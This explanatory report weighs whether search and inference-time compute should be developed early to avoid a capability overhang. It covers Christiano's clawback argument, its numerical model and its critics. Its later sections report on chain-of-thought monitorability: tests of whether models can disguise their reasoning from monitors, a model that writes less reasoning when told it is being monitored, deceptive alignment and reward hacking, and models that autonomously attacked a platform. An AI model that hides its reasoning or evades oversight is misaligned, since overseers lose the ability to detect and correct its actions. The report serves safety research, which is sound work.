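# Should search and inference-time compute be advanced early to avoid an overhang?

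## What search, inference-time compute and overhang mean

A trained AI model usually performs better with more computation when it is used, a better way to search among possible answers, or better software around it. Some AI safety researchers argue that developers should work out these methods early, so that the unused capability of existing models emerges gradually rather than in one later jump. Others reply that this work brings dangerous AI closer, and that the argument is suspiciously convenient for people who want to accelerate AI development anyway.

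Inference means running a trained model, and inference-time compute (also called test-time compute) is the computation used to do it. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) divides the life of a language model into three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. In post-training, its developer refines it, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answer that people prefer. In deployment, people use it. For several years, developers improved models mainly through more pre-training. The methods discussed here are applied after pre-training.

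### How a finished model can do better

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it produces, so if it has to answer straight away, it does no more work on a hard question than on an easy one. If it writes out intermediate steps first, each step becomes input for the next, and the total computation grows with the length of the text. This written reasoning is called a chain of thought. Sometimes asking for it in the prompt is enough to get a model to produce it. Since late 2024, developers have also trained models to write long and useful chains using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Models trained this way are called reasoning models, and OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent one.

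A cruder method is to ask the model the same question many times. Suppose it solves a certain problem in 5% of its attempts. If the attempts were independent, the probability that at least one of 100 would be right is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. The hard part is picking out the right one. A program can run a test suite on each piece of code and keep one that passes. No comparable test exists for essays, and a majority vote among the answers fails whenever the model's most common answer is wrong. This is one reason extra inference helps most, as Ord notes, on tasks with objectively verifiable solutions, such as some mathematics and programming.

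Search means generating and comparing several candidates before settling on one, and the candidates need not be complete answers. In tree search, a program extends a few partial solutions, estimates which are promising, and continues with those. The standard example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs likely moves and an estimate of who is winning. A search algorithm runs that network thousands of times to look many moves ahead. Without search, the network had an estimated Elo rating (the scale that ranks chess and Go players) of 3,055, about the level of a strong professional. Using search during play raised the rating by more than 2,000 points, to 5,185.

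AlphaGo Zero also shows how search can feed back into training. DeepMind had the system play 25,000 games using search, trained the network to predict the moves that search had chosen, and repeated the cycle with the improved network. Training a model to produce directly what previously needed more inference (or a larger model) is called distillation. It blurs the line between making a model and using one, because a search method built for deployment may end up producing a stronger model that needs no search. In 2025, Ord thought it unclear whether repeating this cycle would improve language models as much as it improved AlphaGo Zero.

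The remaining method puts the model inside a program, called scaffolding, that passes the model's commands to a web browser or a code interpreter, returns the results, keeps notes and prompts the model for the next step. The model and scaffolding together are called a language-model agent. Some of the gain comes from extra computation, and some from information the model did not have, such as the error message when its code fails to run.

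Models also use more tokens when their tasks are larger, which doesn't count as getting more out of a model by inference. An agent uses more tokens to finish a week-long job than to correct a typo, just as a person would need more hours. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* reserves the term "inference scaling" for cases where a model makes good use of more computation relative to what a human would cost on the same task. By that standard, the essay tentatively attributes most frontier progress in 2025 to other causes, with the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a likely exception.

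### Why training leaves so much room

Training a model takes far more computation than asking it a question. To generate a token, a model multiplies each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes about 2 operations per parameter. Training takes the same 2 operations per parameter for each token, plus roughly 4 more, because after each prediction the training algorithm works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust every parameter. The usual estimate for training is therefore 6 × parameters × training tokens.

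Take a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens:

- Training takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations.
- Generating one token takes 2 × 10^11 operations.
- The computation that trained the model would therefore generate 3 × 10^13 tokens.

That is enough for 30 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each, or 30 million searches of a million tokens each. The number of parameters cancels out, so on this estimate the compute used to train a model of any size could generate three times as many tokens as the model read in training. These idealised figures leave out the extra compute needed to handle long texts. They also ignore that chips tend to run less efficiently when they generate text than when they train.

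An ordinary answer, then, uses about one thirty-billionth of the computation that went into training the model. Developers keep this amount small because they serve many customers and most questions don't warrant more. But someone with an important question could use 1,000 times as much computation on it, which would still be only a thirty-millionth of the amount used in training. Ord points out that scaling up pre-training tenfold raises the cost of everything the model does, while a user can direct extra inference at a single hard problem.

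According to Ord, current techniques tend to reach a plateau where more computation stops helping, and raising that plateau takes substantial research and engineering. Developers have been doing that work. OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. The two camps disagree about whether it is good to do this kind of research early.

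### Three things called overhang

Loosely, an overhang is a stock of unused resources or capability that could be released quickly once someone learns how or decides to. *Taboo "compute overhang"* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) reports no consensus definition among researchers, and Stein-Perlman asked people to define the term or stop using it. When he asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant, their most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this concept was useless because, with arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would be enough.

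By "overhang", most writers mean *unused hardware*. For one version, AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023) describes a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends developers can train far larger systems than before, and progress leaps. According to the group's earlier *Cruxes for overhang*, this leap happens only if the policy ends suddenly (or someone evades it) and progress can catch up with where it would have been without the ban.

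A different version of the overhang concerns the chips left free after training. devrandom (2024) argues in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* that the hardware used to train a human-level language model could run millions of copies of it at once. The worked example above gives a similar order of magnitude. If training took 100 days, the same chips could then generate about 3.5 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies "thinking" at roughly the pace of human speech.

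With *unused inference-time compute*, by contrast, the model and the chips both exist, but each answer gets only a small part of the computation it could benefit from. The two stocks draw on the same hardware, so giving each copy of a model more computation means running fewer copies. Ord calculates that if a system needs 100 times as much inference to reach some level of ability, its owner can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips.

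Another kind of overhang is *unused skill at elicitation*, which means getting a trained model to show what it can do through prompts, tools, search or light further training. A model may be able to do a task that nobody has yet got it to do, and a better prompt or scaffolding could bring that ability out within days, on the same chips and at little extra cost. In practice, skill and compute are hard to separate, because when performance plateaus, it is often because nobody knows how to use more tokens well.

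The argument for advancing search early concerns unused inference-time compute and unused skill at elicitation, while the better-known argument against pausing AI concerns unused hardware. Evidence about one does not settle the other, because every available chip could be in use for training while developers were still poor at getting the best out of the trained models.

### Timelines and takeoff

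"Timelines" refers to how long it will be until AI reaches a stated level, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. "Takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI, which may be gradual or abrupt. In the best-known test, from alignment researcher Paul Christiano, takeoff is gradual if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This test covers the years before the most powerful systems arrive, so in this usage takeoff begins earlier than the definition suggests.

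For a long time people called a gradual takeoff "slow" and an abrupt one "fast", but a "slow" takeoff can begin earlier than a "fast" one, and will often finish earlier too. *For every choice of AGI difficulty* explains why. In a gradual world, AI systems become useful well before they reach human level. They speed up research, including research on AI, and the money they earn attracts more investment and more people. In an abrupt world, AI does little of value until it crosses some threshold, so it doesn't speed up the work of getting there.

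Suppose AGI needs 20 years of research at today's pace. If the pace stays constant, AGI arrives in year 20. If useful early systems double the pace every five years, the first five years deliver 5 years' worth of that research and the next five deliver 10. The remaining 5 years' worth takes only 15 months, so AGI arrives after a little over 11 years. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten about a forecasting model by the researcher Tom Davidson, makes the same point by overlaying two takeoff curves and showing that the "slow" one is higher at every point.

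The result that a gradual takeoff means earlier AGI depends on holding the difficulty of AGI fixed, and commenters on *For every choice of AGI difficulty* questioned this condition. One person can consistently expect an abrupt takeoff next week while another expects a gradual one between 2150 and 2200, because they disagree about how hard AGI is. One commenter reversed the result by holding something else fixed. If AI half as hard as AGI arrives in the same year whether takeoff is gradual or abrupt, the gradual takeoff can reach AGI later because the remaining progress is slower. Another noted that extra investment doesn't bring AGI forward if the field already has all the money it can use. The result is therefore a strong tendency under one natural assumption. *Continuous doesn't mean slow* also warns that a transition without any sudden jump may still be over too quickly for people to prepare.

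Mixing up the two ideas has confused this debate. In September 2024, shortly after o1 appeared, a post on the forum LessWrong argued that gains from chain of thought implied slower takeoff. A reader asked whether the title should have said "smoother", since better inference clearly left less time before AGI. The poster replied that "slow" was the historical term for a transition lasting months or years, and that under most assumptions such a transition comes earlier. Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, was frustrated by this usage. Raemon had long taken "slow" to mean "later", expected policymakers to make the same mistake, and proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead. This report uses "gradual" and "abrupt".

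The distinction matters because advancing search early would plausibly both make takeoff more gradual and shorten timelines. Defenders of advancing it early mostly accept that timelines would shorten. They hope that slower progress later will offset part of the acceleration, an effect Christiano calls clawback.

### From GPT-3 to reasoning models

The modern discussion of overhang largely starts with Jones (2020), *Are we in an AI overhang?*, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-3. GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in computation and perhaps another $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending around $20 billion a year on research and as much again on capital investment. They could therefore already afford a project 100 times larger, and Jones expected GPT-3 to trigger such projects within months, but it did not. Nine months later Jones conceded that events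 had fallen well short of those fears. Jones still believed that the overhang existed, but persuading the people who held the budgets had turned out to be much harder than expected. The episode suggests that a large unused stock can sit for some time before anybody uses it.

In 2023 the question became one of strategy. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested that short timelines with a slow takeoff might be the safest course. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, by two people outside the company, reconstructed the case for this view as four claims: a slow, continuous takeoff is safer; short timelines make one more likely; time during takeoff is worth more than time before it; and people can get through such a transition safely. The AI Impacts pieces on pauses also appeared that year. Most of this discussion was about hardware and training runs rather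 than search and inference.

Reasoning models changed that. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published a chart showing that the model's score on a hard mathematics test rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computation used for each answer. By January 2025, Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) described a general shift from scaling up training towards scaling up inference. Whether to develop these methods early was no longer a hypothetical question, because they were already on sale. The older worry persisted, and a LessWrong post in December 2025 discussed whether AI was now in a *coding* overhang.

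## The case that progress made now is partly repaid later

The idea of clawback comes from two posts and a long comment that Paul Christiano wrote in 2023, before reasoning models existed. He was defending activities such as research on training models to follow people's preferences against the charge that this work brought dangerous AI closer. He argued that some of the time lost now comes back later, when it is worth more, but he was not urging anyone to speed up AI.

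### From RLHF to agents

Christiano first made the argument in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023). In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. After ChatGPT became a sensation in late 2022, some people in AI safety credited RLHF with much of its success and concluded that the research had hastened dangerous AI.

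Christiano answered that RLHF made little commercial difference at that point, and that other people would have developed it anyway. He added that avoiding it would have created an overhang, because people would have kept underestimating language models. Progress would have been slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He expected such effects to "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing down in this way.

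Christiano made a similar point about money. If developers spend less on scaling now, they can scale up faster later from a lower starting point. He therefore thought it significantly better for the training runs that produce transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of an industrial revolution) to cost $10 billion than $1 billion. A company that has already spent $10 billion will struggle to multiply its budget by ten again.

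Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. In the comments, he estimated that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. A commenter who blamed ChatGPT for an arms race between Google and Microsoft put the delay closer to 8 to 16 weeks. These are all estimates of the change in when powerful AI arrives, so they should already account for any slowdown before then.

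In February 2023, the AI safety company Conjecture argued against the overhang argument in an essay, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. Christiano replied in a comment that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later. He called this "a really strong bet" and said the only open questions were how large the effect is and how much more valuable time is later than now.

In July 2023, he applied the argument to language-model agents in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. ARC Evals (now METR), which tested whether models could do dangerous things, had asked him to explain his views publicly. He wanted the group to publish more about the agents it tested, including details that might help others build better ones, so he had to consider how much harm better agents would do.

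### Why cheap improvements pile up

In 2023, companies were investing billions of dollars in making language models larger. Christiano supposed that they were putting only millions into agents, and that good agent software greatly affects what a model can do. If so, a small team could make AI noticeably better for very little money, because with few people looking, many improvements would still be undiscovered. These might include a better way to divide a task into parts, or a prompt that gets the model to check its own work.

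Once agents begin to earn money, companies hire people to work on them, and the newcomers quickly find the easy improvements. The underlying models are also stronger by then. Christiano calls the stock of improvements that nobody has made yet "dry tinder". If somebody finds some of them early, AI gets better sooner, but the newcomers have less left to find and the later surge is smaller. Christiano was writing about agents in general, but the same reasoning applies to search and any other method that developers have neglected and could improve quickly.

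A toy example shows why progress made now is partly offset by slower progress later. There are 12 easy improvements to find, and the few people working on agents find two a year. After a year, agents become profitable and the pace rises to one a month. The remaining ten improvements then take ten months, so the last is found in month 22.

If a second team also finds two improvements in the first year, agents are a full year ahead of where they would have been when the boom begins, measured at the old pace. But the eight remaining improvements take eight months, so the stock runs out in month 20. By then the lead has shrunk to two months, and slower progress has offset the other ten.

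In this example, the share of the lead that later disappears is 1 − (pace now ÷ pace later), which is 1 − 2/12, or five-sixths. If the boom had only doubled the pace, half the lead would have disappeared, and if the pace had never changed, none of it would have.

In the example, the boom starts on the same date either way. If the second team's work instead makes agents profitable three months sooner, the stock runs out in month 18 and the final lead is four months rather than two. Christiano accepts that this is a real drawback. He expects progress in agents to attract investment to AI as a whole, which leaves less time to react to the risks.

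The repayment also depends on whether money can speed up the work. If each improvement builds on the one before, hiring ten times as many people won't produce them ten times as fast. AI Impacts attached the same condition to the leap after a pause, which is that progress has to be able to catch up. Christiano concedes that agents depend partly on "serial time", meaning work that must happen in sequence, and that technical factors may matter more to their success than the amount of investment.

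Christiano thinks the simplest ideas pass this test easily. Several people independently discovered chain of thought within two months of GPT-3's release, and researchers inside OpenAI had discussed it before they trained the model. He says the technique didn't spread widely at first because few people had access to GPT-3 and it didn't yet work very well. In his comment under Conjecture's essay, he calls "don't think of chain of thought" a particularly bad way to keep progress slow. The idea is fairly obvious and doesn't need long preparation, so the delay ends as soon as people have a reason to look for it.

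A commenter on the July post pointed out that people who work on agents now also learn how to build them, and will still have that skill when stronger models arrive. In the toy example, finding one improvement would then make the next one easier to find, so the lead might last or even grow. Christiano had considered a general version of this objection, that momentum makes progress now accelerate progress later. He admitted that the issue was not completely straightforward, but he thought that both theory and the previous ten years of AI pointed "pretty strongly" the other way, and he said he had not seen anyone set out the alternative. He did not set out his own analysis either, so this part of the case rests largely on his judgement.

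### Putting numbers on the trade

Christiano did not write down a formula, but his estimates fit a simple one. Suppose that better agents speed up AI progress by one day now. Let *c* be the number of days that come back later as slower progress, and let *v* be the value of a later day compared with a day now. The day lost now counts as −1, and the *c* days gained later are worth *v* each:

**Net value = −1 + c × v**

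In July, Christiano guessed that *c* was 0.5 for agents, though he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. He expected some of the repayment to come from general research on agents and some from companies adapting agents to particular kinds of work. He guessed that *v* was about 2, which gives a net value of −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0. The table gives the net value, in present days, for a range of assumptions.

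| Days returned (*c*) | Later day worth the same (*v* = 1) | Worth twice as much (*v* = 2) | Worth three times as much (*v* = 3) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +1.7 |

Losing a day now to regain part of it later breaks even when *v* = 1/*c*, where *c* is the fraction of the day regained and *v* is the value of a later day relative to a day now. Someone who thinks that only a fifth of a day is regained must therefore believe that later days are worth five times as much for the trade to break even. The trade is a net loss if no time is regained, however valuable later time is, or if only part of the day is regained and later time is worth no more than time now.

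The zero in the middle of the table is less exact than it looks. With *v* held at 2, moving *c* across the range that Christiano found plausible changes the result from −1 to +0.8. At −1, accelerating agents is as harmful as a critic would say, while at +0.8 its benefit is almost as large as the harm the critic claimed.

Christiano had two main reasons for valuing later time more highly. First, he expected technical work on AI risk to increase radically as systems became dangerous, because researchers could study real failures in the laboratory and work on models closer to the ones they were worried about. The figure of 2 comes from this first reason, though he added that in many cases a later day would be worth much more. Second, he thought that governments respond mainly to what AI can already do. For policy, he considered one extra day in 2023 far better than two extra days a few years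 earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times. Two more doublings would make *v* equal to 4, and the trade would then be worthwhile if more than a quarter of a day came back.

Late in AI development, AI systems could do much of the safety research themselves, which might also make *v* high. Christiano leaves this out because he thinks the same systems would also do capabilities research, cancelling the effect by making later time harder to win back. For example, if AI labour doubled *v* from 2 to 4 but halved *c* from 0.5 to 0.25, *c* × *v* would still be 1.

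The formula also assumes that no catastrophe happens before the offsetting benefit arrives. A commenter on the July post called this a key assumption and saw a non-negligible chance that the next major jump in capabilities would be catastrophic. Even a 10% chance that the benefit never arrives would lower Christiano's central result from 0 to −0.1. That figure understates the problem, because if the acceleration helped cause the catastrophe, the loss would be far greater than one day.

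The calculation covers only time. Christiano also believes that agents are safer than larger models of equal ability, because people can read and understand the agents' intermediate steps.

### Why software and hardware differ

In a footnote to the July post, Christiano says that *c* has to average zero across all forms of AI progress. Suppose all of it, including the ideas, money, chips and trained researchers, moved forward by one day. Everything afterward would happen exactly one day earlier, and no later slowdown would offset the gain. So if *c* is positive for some kinds of progress, it has to be negative for others.

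A negative *c* means that a day of acceleration now becomes more than a day later. Suppose AI needs both good agent software and a large supply of chips. When investment rises, companies can improve the software quickly, but chip factories take years to build, so chips then limit progress. Expanding the chip supply early therefore speeds up the slowest part of the process, and the effect grows. If *c* were −0.5, one day of acceleration now would eventually become a day and a half. With *v* at 2, the net value would be −1 − 1 = −2, twice the original loss.

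Christiano's rule of thumb is that *c* is positive for neglected areas, because they can expand easily later, and negative for areas that already receive heavy investment. He thinks *c* is probably positive for all software progress and all investment specific to machine learning, and is well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of computing hardware.

One of Christiano's own examples seems to contradict this. He says that if AI companies bought all the available GPUs (the chips used to train and run most AI models), they would get an immediate boost from training bigger models. The next boost would come more slowly, because TSMC, the chip manufacturer, would have to make more GPUs, and the one after that would require new factories. In this case, spending on hardware now slows progress later. The two claims are compatible, because buying existing chips uses up a stock,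 whereas making more or better chips adds to it. Christiano thought that the overhang argument applied to some extent to most AI investment in 2023, but that it mattered more for agents than for hardware or for making models more efficient.

So the argument can't justify speeding up AI in general, because when *c* is zero, the net value is −1 no matter how valuable later time is. At most, it supports advancing some kinds of progress relative to others.

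This also clarifies Christiano's broader suggestion, in a comment under Conjecture's essay, that making AI *look* a year better would bring powerful AI forward by only half a year. Other things also have to happen, such as building computers, training staff and turning models into products. Impressive AI speeds these up by less than a year, so research that gets ahead has to wait for them to catch up. In the same discussion, he estimated that capabilities research makes up less than 30% of everything that shortens timelines.

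### GPT-4 in 2012

Christiano illustrates the argument with an alternative history in which humanity trained GPT-4 in 2012, about a decade before OpenAI released it in March 2023. The project would have cost $250 million and used a larger community of researchers and more, but worse, computers. Christiano thinks the world would have been safer as a result.

In that world, he says, raising spending further would have become prohibitively difficult, and further progress in machine learning would have needed large amounts of labour. Regulators would have had an easier job. AI would already have been using a much larger share of the world's computers, leaving less spare hardware to run more copies of a model. If AI systems had then begun to improve AI, the resulting "intelligence explosion" would plausibly have been several times slower.

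An obvious objection is that the world was better prepared for GPT-4 in 2022 than it would have been in 2012. Christiano considered this but doubted that ten extra years of preparation had made up for the disadvantages of waiting.

He had used a similar example in February, in the discussion of Conjecture's essay. If someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, he suggested, AI might have reached its 2023 level in 2018. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, so AI would have been ten years ahead at first and about five years ahead by the end. Half of the lead would have been lost, matching the *c* of 0.5 he later guessed for agents.

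These histories illustrate the mechanism well, but they are weak evidence for it, since nobody can check what would have happened. They also depend on hardware improving at roughly its actual pace while spending and research speed up. A spectacular success in 2012 might have persuaded companies to build AI chips years earlier, and Christiano's footnote implies that accelerating chips is the worst kind of acceleration.

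The example also doesn't carry over easily to the present. In 2012, hardly anyone was doing useful work to prepare for advanced AI, so losing a year would have done little harm. By 2023, Christiano thought, society was investing much more heavily in understanding and adapting to the AI it already had. Developers were also on course to scale up by another factor of 100,000 "distressingly quickly", regardless of what anyone did about agents. He was therefore more ambivalent about acceleration at that point, and thought it was harmful in expectation.

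### What Christiano concluded

Christiano's view of AI progress in general is more negative than the clawback argument might suggest. In the discussion under Conjecture's essay, he said that faster progress had probably switched from net positive to net negative around the time of GPT-3. He thought it was probably still net negative in 2023, though less harmful than someone who ignored clawback would think. He also thought it fairly likely that he would later decide faster progress had been beneficial after all, because safety work in 2023 had mattered so little compared with later work. But he said that progress at that time could be significantly harmful if catastrophically risky AI was very close. In another comment, he said that people worried about existential risk should generally want AI deployment to be "slower and smoother".

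He was ambivalent about agents specifically, and would have been even if they had no safety advantages. Counting those advantages, he tentatively guessed that better agent design was positive. He still said he would hesitate to accelerate agents deliberately to improve safety, and he strongly discouraged anyone from trying. He reasoned that capabilities researchers would already be looking for these improvements, so an extra person working on them for the sake of safety would achieve very little.

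Clawback is large when other people would soon have found the same improvements anyway, but in that case finding them first doesn't change much. The argument is therefore a better reason not to worry too much about accelerating agents by accident than to do it on purpose. Christiano used it in the first way. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about what models can do were 5 to 10 times larger than the harm from the resulting acceleration, and the benefits he had in mind came mostly from better precautions and better policy.

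He also considered an extreme case, in which existing language models could already be transformative with the right agent built around them. He said this would strengthen his position. The overwhelming priority would then be to notice the overhang and slow progress past GPT-4, so that people could get transformative work out of relatively safe existing models instead of "overshooting badly" with larger ones.

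A commenter under Conjecture's essay had imagined much the same situation as Christiano but concluded the opposite: if closing an overhang is all that remains before AGI, closing it faster seems obviously bad. The two disagree about what happens after developers discover the right agent design. Christiano's argument holds only if developers stop building bigger models once they learn how capable their models are, which is also when bigger models have become most profitable. If they continue, finding the design early has only brought transformative AI forward.

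## The case that search gives safer systems and earlier warning

Even someone who expects no clawback, meaning no time regained later, could want search and agents early if systems that use them are safer than larger models that are equally capable without them. Supporters claim that people can read these systems' reasoning, that running today's model with extra inference shows what the next one will do, and that high running costs limit the number of copies at first.

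### Reasoning that people can read

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano thought that, at the same level of capability, a fairly weak language model working inside an agent was considerably safer than a stronger model doing more of the work internally. The agent splits the task into parts people understand.

AutoGPT, an early agent program from 2023, is an example of the kind of agent Christiano had in mind. Its user gives it a goal, and the program repeatedly prompts a language model to propose and carry out the next step. The model learned from human writing, so it tends to propose steps that a person would approve of. Nobody has to turn the goal into a score for the model to maximise, which removes the usual cause of reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its developer wanted. Christiano thought agents like this could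 become about as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared.

He also worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing some other goal. He thought the risk grew with the complexity of whatever developers train end to end, as a single unit, so a weaker model connected to other components in ways people designed would be less likely to become deceptive. People could also inspect and change the intermediate steps.

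Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that companies were unlikely to build agents this way. He said that AutoGPT didn't work and that he knew of almost no task where splitting the work among sub-processes beat a good prompt. He expected developers to put models into complicated, game-like environments and use reinforcement learning to teach them long-term planning. The result would still be a language-model agent, but it would be hard to audit. He called this approach "among the worst ways AI could develop" for anyone hoping to align it, and suggested that Christiano say he favoured one particular way of building agents rather than agents in general.

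Another commenter countered that Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code, got worse when its developers removed parts of its scaffolding. Habryka accepted the example but suspected that it reflected outsiders' limited access to the models. He guessed that OpenAI would solve the same problem mostly with reinforcement learning, plus a little scaffolding.

Christiano answered that his safety argument was about better scaffolding and did not cover better end-to-end training, which narrows the claim a good deal. Elsewhere in the discussion he defended "process-based" reinforcement learning, in which an overseer judges each action on its merits and the reward doesn't depend on what the action leads to. Developers often train reasoning models the opposite way, by rewarding final answers that a program can check.

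The two men also made predictions, which can now be compared with events.

| Question | Christiano in 2023 | Habryka in 2023 | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will written reasoning keep improving performance? | Yes, and its advantage over immediate answers will grow | Models will learn to do the same thing internally | Reasoning models gained a great deal from it, but immediate answers improved too |
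| How much will end-to-end training matter? | Marginally, and probably less than RLHF | A lot | A lot: reinforcement learning produced the reasoning models |
| Will models trained this way still reason in steps that people can follow? | Yes, at least superficially | Their written reasoning will become less faithful | Largely yes until early 2026, then a marked decline in at least one leading model |

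Christiano also gave a 50% chance that splitting a task among sub-processes, each seeing only part of the context, would help about as much as chain of thought. That prediction is hard to score because it had no agreed test or date.

Habryka was clearly right about training, but he and Christiano disagreed less about readability than the table suggests. Christiano expected written reasoning to become less faithful on questions of any fixed difficulty, because a better model can answer them without writing out the steps. Later, under the same post, one commenter called Habryka's prediction largely falsified, since models were still poor at combining even two remembered facts without writing anything down. A reply pointed out that models already solve most ordinary problems with no visible reasoning and need it only for the hardest ones. For safety, a lot depends on whether planning something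 dangerous remains hard enough that a model has to write it down.

### How readable the reasoning has stayed

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Monitorability is a weaker requirement, met if the reasoning contains enough information for a person or another AI model to notice misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) called monitorability a promising but fragile opportunity for safety and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

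By the end of 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* had reported that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. OpenAI's research also came close to testing Christiano's comparison directly. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the company found that a relatively small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful model that reasons briefly. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computation to get the same result.

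A study that OpenAI published with university researchers in March 2026 tested whether models could disguise their reasoning. It gave them instructions about their chain of thought, such as to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" while thinking. Success would be worrying because a model that can shape its reasoning at will might be able to hide something from a monitor. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that the study covered more than 13 leading models. Success rates ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most were below 10%. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", noticed that it had already used the word and then used it four more times. The same models followed such instructions in their final answers 37.8% to 69.3% of the time.

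Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks weakened models' control over their chains of thought by more than a factor of ten over the course of training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, another paper from early 2026, reports that the same kind of training spontaneously improves how well a model's reasoning can be monitored. Both results count against Habryka's expectation that reinforcement learning would push reasoning out of sight. OpenAI titled its summary of the first result *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

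Six months later, however, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, for reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking changed its reasoning as instructed 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the March results, because control depends on the length of the reasoning, but the rise across the three models is steep. Astra also sometimes wrote much less reasoning when told that someone was monitoring it.

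OpenAI noted that the evidence that Astra could evade monitors came largely from tests in which researchers told it to try. It also reported that they found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text, and that overall Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. The first point is weaker than it sounds, because the company's standard monitorability evaluations also show a decrease, according to the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*. The card calls the decrease "substantial", as The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports, and finds it across most output lengths.

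Part of the public argument was about Astra's design. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, explains that part of the model is a "looped transformer". An ordinary model passes each token through its layers once, while a looped one repeats some layers several times before writing the next token, so it does more processing between words. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a four-layer model goes through layers 2 and 3 three times, so the data get eight layers of processing: 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4.

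Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the longest run of computation in Astra between written tokens was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. By his account, the loops are no worse for monitoring than a somewhat deeper model, and developers had been building deeper models for years without complaint. This seems a fair answer about Astra itself, but several of the experts Kahn spoke to were more worried about the precedent, because another company could use many more loops. Pachocki had also put his name to the 2025 position paper. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the position paper asked developers to report changes of this kind.

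Later research suggests that the design is only one cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November and co-written by Pachocki, examined how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control the reasoning they write. Better pre-training and some architectural changes increased what models could do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. The reinforcement learning result is hard to reconcile with the March study, and it suggests that the effect depends on how developers do the training. Both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability. Inc. Russia notes that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors. OpenAI still expects models' reasoning to become less useful for monitoring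 them as they become more intelligent.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence about pre-training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and models with lower perplexity reliably do more without writing their reasoning down. This supports Christiano's comparison: a bigger or better-trained model really does need to show less of its work. But it also means that advancing search protects readability only to the extent that developers use it *instead of* better base models, and so far they have used both.

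The decline may be partly reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. It improved monitorability in all three models they tested, whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor. These results don't show whether it would work on a leading commercial model. Developers can also reduce monitorability by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had graded some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, which risks teaching a model to write reasoning that looks good. Redwood Research judged in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that OpenAI's follow-up evidence removed about 80% of the resulting concern.

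So the comparison at the centre of Christiano's claim has held up better than his forecast of how companies would build agents. A defender can also point out that, from o1 in September 2024 until at least early 2026, leading models did their hardest thinking in mostly readable text, which has already proved useful. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford told Kahn that when several OpenAI models autonomously attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, their chains of thought were one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. Had the same abilities come from larger models alone, investigators would probably have had less to read. But inference-time compute does not guarantee readable reasoning. Looping, for example, spends more computation on each token without producing any text.

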